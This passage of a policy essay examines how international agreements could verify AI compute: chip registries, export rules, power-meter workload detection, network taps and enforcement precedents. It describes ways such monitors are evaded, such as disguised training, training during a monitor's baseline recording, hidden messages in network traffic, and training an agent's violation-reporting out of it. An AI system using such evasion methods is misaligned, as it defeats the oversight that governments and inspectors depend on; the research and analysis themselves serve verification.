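| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 225 MW | $5 billion |

These figures probably make inspection look easier than it would be. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so about 4,400 of Nvidia's B200s could replace the 10,000 H100s and use around 9 megawatts. Training with less precise arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume, would again cut the number of chips by more than half. A developer with 10,000 H100s could also match Grok 4's total training computation by running them for about four years.

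The largest project would be very hard to hide. It would need its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites could photograph during construction, and a power company would notice a new customer using as much electricity as a small city. Its owner would also have to buy or smuggle $5 billion worth of chips.

The smallest project could run on 40 servers in an ordinary office building. Satellites would not detect it, its electricity bill would not stand out, and one buyer could acquire so few servers through several shell companies. Only an informer or a registry that tracked chips from the factory onward would be likely to reveal it.

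At 14 megawatts, an analyst might see cooling units and transformers in a satellite image, but many factories have those too. Power records would expose a supposed warehouse that used as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at noon. They would be much less useful if the project rented space in a real data center. In April 2026, for example, a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to somebody else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough power for nearly 49,000 H100s. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

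Inspectors also cannot work out the number of chips from a data center's power use alone, because chips often draw less than their rated power, the other equipment varies, and imported chips may sit unused for a long time (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*). Purchase data is a better clue at the scale of 10,000 chips, since that many fill about 1,250 servers.

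National estimates are far too rough to find any of these projects. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and 10,000 is less than one in 1,500 of those. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst estimates China's stock from the demand for AI services, assuming that about 20% of its chips are busy at any moment. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Grok 4 project would need. Such estimates help in judging who is ahead, but an agreement needs a list of individual chips.

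Governments could also use the formula to define a dangerous quantity for chips, which have none. If they agreed on a training limit and an inspection schedule, they could calculate how many chips would be enough to reach the limit between inspections. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 320 H100s with inspections every 90 days, or about 80 with annual inspections. Unlike the figure for plutonium, this number would need regular revision as chips and algorithms improved.

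### The tools in late 2026

Export licensing is the most developed tool. The American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half a percent of the computation used to train Grok 4, so the rule covers far less computing power than frontier training requires.

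According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers must ask a data center about its customers. If it will not answer, the government presumes that the suppliers knew of a forbidden use. Linked sites count as one. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a license, although US-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly. These rules create records that a registry could use, but the records are scattered among many companies.

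Congress is close to requiring checks on the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would cover advanced AI chips sent abroad. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department could accept something much weaker than electronic tracking. The version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March allowed some existing business practices to count toward the requirement, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

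A server can use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be, by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in Shenzhen. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another computer in the right place could answer for it. A chip that does not reply may be broken, switched off or in another country, so a registry would have to treat it as missing until an inspector saw it.

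In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

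The company's later actions support him. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are, but it was optional for owners when Nvidia first released it, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On November 30, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the two newest generations, not on the H100 or H200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

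Physical inspection is slower and can also be fooled. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring set up replica servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones went to China in unmarked boxes. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the ring's intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that some $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. An inspector who had each chip sign a message would have noticed the replicas. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the House text mentions only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at short notice. The objection is fair, and the Commerce Department could address it in the detailed rules.

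None of these measures covers chips made in China. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and China's output seems to be limited less by processor production than by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which will probably grow in 2027 and 2028. American policy has also made the rest of China's chips harder to count. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% payment. Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Licensed chips come with a named buyer and an address, but smuggled ones do not, and no foreigner counts the domestic ones. A government that refuses to sell chips to a country cannot expect a good record of the chips that country has, though withholding them may well be worthwhile because it slows Chinese developers directly.

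### Objections to relying on a count

A developer could avoid having one conspicuous data center by spreading training across many small ones. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model this way on machines on three continents, although it used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Satellites and power records would not reveal chips spread out like this, but a count of all chips would still show that they were missing. A registry that ignored small sites would miss them too. Scher and colleagues' draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, so a developer could split 10,000 H100s among 625 exempt clusters. The registry should therefore record every chip at the factory, even if inspectors never visit the small owners.

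Chips sold before the registry existed are a harder problem. Manufacturers' sales records would supply a first list, and governments could offer an amnesty to owners who declared chips they should not have. Any chips that stayed hidden would become a smaller share of the total as long as sales kept growing quickly. Global sales of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up only about a sixth of all the computing power ever sold. But an agreement that limited new production would end that growth, and the hidden chips would then remain a meaningful share of the total until they wore out.

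Governments can use a chip count to estimate how much hardware a cheat might have, but not how much it could achieve with that hardware, because algorithms improve. At the historical rate of a threefold efficiency gain a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their chips secret, since rivals could learn a lot about their plans from the number and location of the chips. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that operators in Malaysia, which plans a disclosure law for 2027, have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. The analyst adds that some operators rent out only space and power and may not know who uses the chips. Registries can address many of these concerns. The IAEA keeps companies' nuclear accounts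 confidential, and a chip registry could store its entries in encrypted form and let inspectors open only the ones for the site they were visiting.

Government secrecy will be harder to overcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards, and they have offered only some civilian sites for inspection. The United States and China, which most need to reassure each other about chips, are also the leading AI developers, so they would have to accept the kind of safeguards that the nuclear powers required only of others. The American measures of 2026 track only chips that leave the United States and give China no way to check the much larger number that stay.

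## Checking what the chips are used for

An inspector can count 10,000 chips in a declared data center but cannot tell by looking at them what they are used for. They might be running a model for customers, training a larger one, or running thousands of AI agents that do research for the next model. The owner could show which by giving the inspector access to its models, code and data, but rivals would most like to steal these. A useful check has to show whether the owner followed the rules while revealing very little else.

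### Declared and undeclared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme for checking training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of a model in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that retraining from the record would produce the saved copies. A copy that matched no record would point to a hidden run. To protect secrets, inspectors would mostly handle hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes but do not reveal its contents.

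Shavit conceded that the scheme would miss small training runs and older chips without the right security features. It would also do nothing about a finished model once somebody had copied it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended the idea to the use of finished models. Inspectors must check that the work an owner declares is real and permitted, and that the owner has left nothing out. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence, all of which a cheat would have to get past: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. But the methods are meant for thousands of chips working for months, and 320 H100s could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 90 days.

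*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how governments might verify several kinds of agreement. It points out that secrecy matters more for some information than for other information. A method that is acceptable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets.

### Rerunning a sample

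The owner could declare every job its chips have done, stating which model ran, on what data, and with what result. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of these jobs. If the results match, the declarations for those jobs were probably true.

The rerun needs the owner's model, so Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small "trusted cluster". Inspectors would supply and guard the computers, and the owner would guard the room, search people as they left and block radio signals. The cluster could take in a lot of information but would release only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail".

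Sampling makes this affordable. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, the probability that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of declared jobs were false, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks about a 95% chance. These odds are almost the same whether the owner declared a million jobs or a billion. Rarer lies take more checks to find. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of records.

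The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false job. In practice, small rounding differences prevent AI chips from repeating a computation exactly, so inspectors have to accept near matches. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might fake results it never computed. If a rerun exposed only half of the false jobs, inspectors would need about 600 checks to reach 95%.

Inspectors should also sample jobs in proportion to the computing time they used, so that a run that used 1% of the chip-hours has a 1% chance of being picked on each draw. If every job were equally likely to be picked, a huge forbidden training run might have only a one-in-a-million chance.

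These checks can't detect undeclared work. If an owner trains a model and leaves it off the list, everything on the list can still be true. The share of false jobs is then zero, so the chance of finding one in n checks is 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero however many checks the inspectors make.

Inspectors therefore have to account for all the chips' time. Ten thousand chips can run for a total of 21.6 million hours in 90 days. If the declared jobs add up to 19 million, the owner has to explain the other 2.6 million. The owner may say that the chips were idle or that the jobs ran slowly, so inspectors need their own evidence of how hard the chips were working. Even a 5% error would leave the equivalent of 500 chips unaccounted for, more than enough to break the draft treaty's limit.

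### Power meters

Power use can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing as well as how much. During training, a chip regularly stops processing data to update the model's parameters, and its power draw dips briefly. These pauses do not occur when the chip is running a model for customers.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished between training, serving users (inference) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

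The researchers then disguised training in four ways. A detector prepared for other disguises still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises also cut the cheat's training speed by 28% to 69%. That slowdown is a real deterrent in a race, though a weaker one for a state with spare chips.

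In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work and flagged everything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognize cheating. The idea comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary requests to a model. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

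The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from, which inspectors have to make on the owner's chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was easy to notice. But if an owner trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and would then fail to detect it, with no sign that anything was wrong.

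The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms on single chips, since a large training run involves many chips at once, but nobody has tried this. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

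Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* expresses much more confidence that such tools could let the two countries slow automated research without trusting each other. Amodo hosted the chips for both experiments, so it stands to benefit if the field grows.

Power readings reveal less than most evidence, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct a model's design. An owner would therefore want to limit how detailed the readings were and who kept them. The method also needs a sensor on every or nearly every chip, and probably someone on site to guard the sensors.

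### Network taps

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables between a data center and the outside world. Their device would compute a hash of everything that goes in or out and send only the hashes to inspectors. The owner would keep the original data. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash, and the owner could not substitute different data because its hash would not match. A trusted cluster would then check that the declared model produced the outputs.

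Each side would suspect the other of using the device against it. Inspectors would worry that the owner could hide messages in the timing of signals or in spare fields of the network traffic, so the device would reset both. The owner would worry that the inspectors could receive more than hashes, so a simple optical splitter would let the owner see everything the inspectors get, but not change it. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made.

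The device has not been built, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, though they acknowledge it would not directly stop the work itself. It would be a strong obstacle to moving a stolen or secretly trained model, which is an enormous file, but a weaker one for automated research, because a better training method may fit on a page.

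Taps on the links between chips inside the data center would reveal more. Baker and colleagues think the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Governments could also limit the capacity of the links. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while small groups of chips can serve customers separately, so slow links would hamper training but still let companies serve customers. They would hardly affect AI systems that do research, because these can also run on small groups of chips.

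### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could keep its own record of what it does. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which model, code and data produced a given result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Together, these features could reveal more about compliance than any outside sensor while exposing less unrelated information.

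Versions of these features exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. With these features, an institute could ask a model secret questions about biological weapons without relying on the company's promise not to record them.

But the features are not secure enough to withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions. A flaw in the physical design usually lasts the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States would also have to trust certificates from Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust those from Nvidia's.

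Some proposals would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licenses. A system for checking how chips are used could then also be used to punish, and whoever issued the licenses could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown.

### What the missile inspectors saw

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1987, when they agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each government wanted proof that the other had stopped making them, but neither would show how its missiles worked.

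The factory at Votkinsk in Russia was especially hard to monitor because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and the first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside. American inspectors moved to Votkinsk and watched the factory gate around the clock. They could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. They measured larger loads, used an X-ray machine with a restricted view to check the size of a missile inside its closed canister, and could have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket factory in Utah under the same rules.

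At missile bases, inspectors held a neutron detector near the closed canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of radiation. Inspectors could tell them apart without learning how a warhead was built. Under the later START treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Baker and colleagues note that escorts from the host country stayed with the inspectors throughout.

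These methods worked because the negotiators found one physical feature that separated a permitted object from a forbidden one. The dip in power use during training is such a feature, and a network tap at the edge of a data center serves much the same purpose as the guards at Votkinsk. Nobody has found a similar feature for automated research, because an AI doing research can draw the same power as one doing ordinary customer service.

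Human inspectors would still be useful. They could confirm that the sensors were in place, count machines, look for unexplained cables and see whether chips that the owner had declared idle were switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven of them rely on inspectors on site, while only three would rerun declared work. They expect that governments could keep monitored data centers under control even if the technical methods fall short, because inspectors could have the power to a whole building cut. This is true but expensive, since it would stop the hospital's chatbot along with the forbidden research. (Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and political costs out of their analysis.)

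### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator embedded in an AI company, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September, could learn things that a sensor on a cable can't detect. The evaluator could read research plans, attend meetings, see which teams get chips and ask why a model behaved oddly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this access could make an unapproved training run very hard to hide, and compares hiding one to sneaking a plane past an air traffic controller.

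A company can host outside evaluators without any new technology. They need only a contract, a desk and a login. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the main American testing agency place its own staff in the companies, and that its budget rise from the current $15 million to at least $84 million a year. A company would find it harder to dismiss evaluators who answer to a government than evaluators it had invited. But after a few years of working alongside the company's staff, government evaluators might still come to share the company's views. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors permanently at power plants, limits how long each inspector may stay at one plant.

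Embedded evaluators are a poor fit for an agreement between rivals because they learn nearly everything. The American government would not let a Chinese official sit in OpenAI's research meetings. Each country could place its own evaluators and report their findings to the other, but the other would have to take those findings on trust. Fist and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which an AI system that both sides trust would read a company's records and report only on compliance. But each side would have good reason to suspect a system that the other had trained.

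### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know about work that their company has not declared. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff read, in confidence, parts of their employer's declarations to inspectors, since an engineer cannot report a false declaration without knowing what it says. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not quietly cut off a possible informant. Inspectors would ask only about a narrow list of topics, to protect trade secrets.

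A rough calculation shows why relying on whistleblowers could work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%. The true figures would be lower because employees' decisions to report are not independent, and a government running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

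Automation also makes it harder to rely on staff to report violations, just when governments need them to. As AI agents take over engineers' work, fewer people are left who might speak up. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to report violations, but a developer who meant to cheat could train that behavior out, though it would have to hide this from its remaining staff.

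Legislatures could protect whistleblowers now. A US bill introduced in May 2025 would protect people who report security flaws in AI systems, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Protection would be harder in China, where an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project could be charged with spying. An agreement would have to make such conversations legal in advance. Intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations in any case, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than from its own inspectors.

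### How to see automated research

A limit on training runs can miss self-improvement altogether, because much of the research consists of small experiments. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 training runs of just under 10²² FLOP each. None would need permission under Scher and colleagues' thresholds, so their draft would have to rely on its separate restrictions on research to cover them.

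AI agents that do research may not train any models for most of the day. They read, write code and plan experiments, which uses chips in the same way as serving customers. Suppose a chip can produce 500 tokens (fragments of words) a second for a large model, and an agent needs 50 a second to work at a good pace. Ten thousand chips could then run 100,000 agents at once. The owner could switch those chips from customers to research in minutes, and a power monitor trained to treat serving customers as normal would raise no alarm.

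Inspectors would have to look for other signs. The easiest to check is how much computing power goes to research. Most of what a model writes for customers leaves the data center, while most of what a research agent writes stays inside, so inspectors could compare the number of tokens the chips produced with the number customers received. This comparison would be rough, because models often reason at length before giving a short answer and a company could invent a customer. But the comparison would probably expose a company that used half of a data center's chips for research and claimed to use 5%.

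The number of agents is a more direct sign, and companies should be able to read it from their internal accounts. But an agent is not a stable unit, because one can start ten others and a faster model does more work in the same hour. It would be better to record the tokens or chip-hours that internal accounts use, and to have evaluators sample those accounts to see what the agents are working on. A company may also not know what its own agents are doing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

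The third sign is the pace of improvement. Evaluators could have the company train a small test model every few months with its latest methods, and measure how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score. This would separate gains due to better methods from those due to extra chips, without waiting for finished models. If the compute needed had been falling threefold a year and began to fall sixfold, research would have sped up, regardless of what the company said about its agents. The methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the test should run in a trusted cluster that releases only the ratio between successive results. Tests on small models would miss improvements that only work at large scale.

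American law requires almost none of this. A bill from June 2026 would make companies report internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Another, from July, would require regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models. Fist and colleagues support both kinds of reporting but would let companies choose whether to publish figures on the progress of automation. That seems too trusting, since the company speeding up fastest would have the most reason to stop publishing.

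### Whether scarce chips would slow it down

How much these signs matter depends on whether automated researchers would run short of computing power. One view is that they would, because their ideas have to be tested. A thousand agents can produce a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but if the chips allow only a hundred experiments a week, adding agents will not speed up the testing. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so the decisive tests also need the most computing power. On this view, a cap on research compute would restrain self-improvement however clever the agents became.

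The other view is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ones, stop bad ones early and find bugs before wasting a week of computing time. They can also design experiments that use less computing time, so the same chips can run more of them each year. Human researchers at AI companies differ a lot in how much they get out of the same number of chips, which suggests there is room for improvement.

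The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Data on four companies over ten years is too little to choose between the two versions, and the companies had few automated researchers in that period. Fist and colleagues find good evidence that companies are moving toward full automation, but less evidence that it would speed up progress dramatically.

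If compute is the bottleneck for AI progress, inspectors can concentrate on chip-hours, which they may be able to measure from outside within a few years. If it is not, a company could make rapid progress on a few percent of its chips, within the margin of error of the power meters and token counts, and only people inside the company would be likely to notice. Governments that cannot tell which is true would be unwise to rely on sensors alone. They are also short of people to improve the sensors. Fist and colleagues say that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification.

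## Responding when a state breaks the rules

If power-meter readings or a whistleblowing engineer reveal that a country is hiding a training run, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and how to respond. The nuclear system has the longest experience with such decisions, and its process has five steps.

| Step | Who decides | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | IAEA inspectors, or a government that passes on intelligence | The evidence is secret or ambiguous |
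| Request for explanation | The IAEA's director general | The accused delays or lies |
| Inspection | The director general asks, and the agency's board can call it urgent | The accused refuses entry |
| Formal finding | A majority of the 35-country board | Members vote with their allies |
| Response | The UN Security Council, with nine of 15 votes | Any of the five permanent members vetoes it |

The IAEA can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's rights, but only the UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto any action against itself over AI. The two-country council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, which is partly why the draft lets any party use force as a last resort.

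### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two waste sites it had not declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider leaving.

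A bargain with the United States achieved more. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and the freeze lasted eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month. The board reported North Korea to the Council again, but the Council took no action.

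North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on October 9, 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board first found the country in violation of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration of its nuclear material within months, but the Council was slow to act because China did not want its neighbor to collapse and the United States did not want a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

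### Iran

Governments tried much harder with Iran. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate first. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until December 2006.

In a 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, give up most of its stockpile and accept wider inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for a bomb after breaking the rules, from two or three months to about a year.

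The deal also included a way around the veto, which diplomats call a "snapback". If one of its parties complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Unless the vote passed, the sanctions came back automatically, so a veto could only restore them.

The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% used in bombs. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. On June 12 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors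 had been due at a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan on the day Israel began bombing. They have never seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback that August, and the sanctions returned in late September. But Russia and China say the move was invalid and that all the sanctions lapsed when the deal expired in October 2025. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that a year later the committee meant to supervise the sanctions had not met. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in twenty years. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, though 11 of the Council's 15 members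 supported it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Because of the snapback, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could still refuse to carry them out.

By then the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran a second time, in February 2026. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June led to no nuclear agreement. In November the IAEA reported that it could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). As of December 4 the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

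Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and supporters of the strikes can fairly say that inspections never did that. But the bombing also ended outside monitoring of the uranium. Inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025 and have not entered the bombed sites since. Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. American diplomats answer that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war. That is a good answer about safety, but any government that lets inspectors in will remember that military action has now followed the IAEA's findings twice.

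### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the government responsible. The threat worked well because Syria had an easy way to avoid being bombed. By June 2014, it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

Syria's government had not declared all of its chemical weapons program, and in spring 2014 it began dropping chlorine on rebel areas. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, the body that runs the chemical weapons treaty, blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigation. The treaty's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW itself name attackers.

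In April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks, the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organization. This probably mattered little to President Assad. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018. These strikes were a more visible punishment, but each was over within hours, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Inspectors had to wait until then for a government that would help them look for the rest of Syria's chemical weapons.

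### Comparing the responses

Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips is the quickest peaceful response to a secret AI project, because a few supplier countries can do it without asking the Council. But the offender keeps the chips it has, which last for years, and the forbidden project may need only months. The cutoff would take effect without that delay if chips stopped working when their licenses weren't renewed. Ammann suggests in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that security features in chips could prevent some violations of an agreement as well as detect them. None of this would work on a country that makes its own chips. The United States also has less left to threaten China with, because it already withholds many of its best chips.

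Broader sanctions work slowly, if at all. By early December 2026, the American blockade of Iran had turned back 163 ships, but Iran was still getting about $1 billion worth of oil past it and calling its demands non-negotiable. Few governments would attempt that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

Suspending shared benefits, such as access to joint research, is too mild to stop a great power but may work for biological risks. The usual offender there would be a government that fails to police its laboratories and DNA suppliers, and it might well start policing them to keep its access to equipment or avoid trade penalties like those in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme.

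When one of two equal powers breaks an agreement, the other can also respond without an institution by ceasing to comply. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Five years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Withdrawal is a poor deterrent against secret AI research, because the state that cheated keeps its head start and the limits disappear for everyone.

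Sabotage and force are the remaining options. Both can work quickly enough, but mistakes are hard to undo. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it suspected of making an ingredient for nerve gas. Satellite images and a soil sample had seemed to support the suspicion, but American officials never produced convincing proof. Lewis cites the case as a warning. A secret AI project would be at least as easy to misidentify, since from above it may look like any other data center.

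### When cheating pays

Let p be the chance that others catch a cheat and act in time. Cheating pays when

(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty.

A threat of punishment deters a state only if the probability of catching a violation is greater than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, that probability must exceed one third, which a decent inspectorate could probably achieve. If the gain rises to 1,000 and the penalty stays the same, it must exceed 98%.

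| Gain from cheating | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 200 | Penalty of 2,000 |
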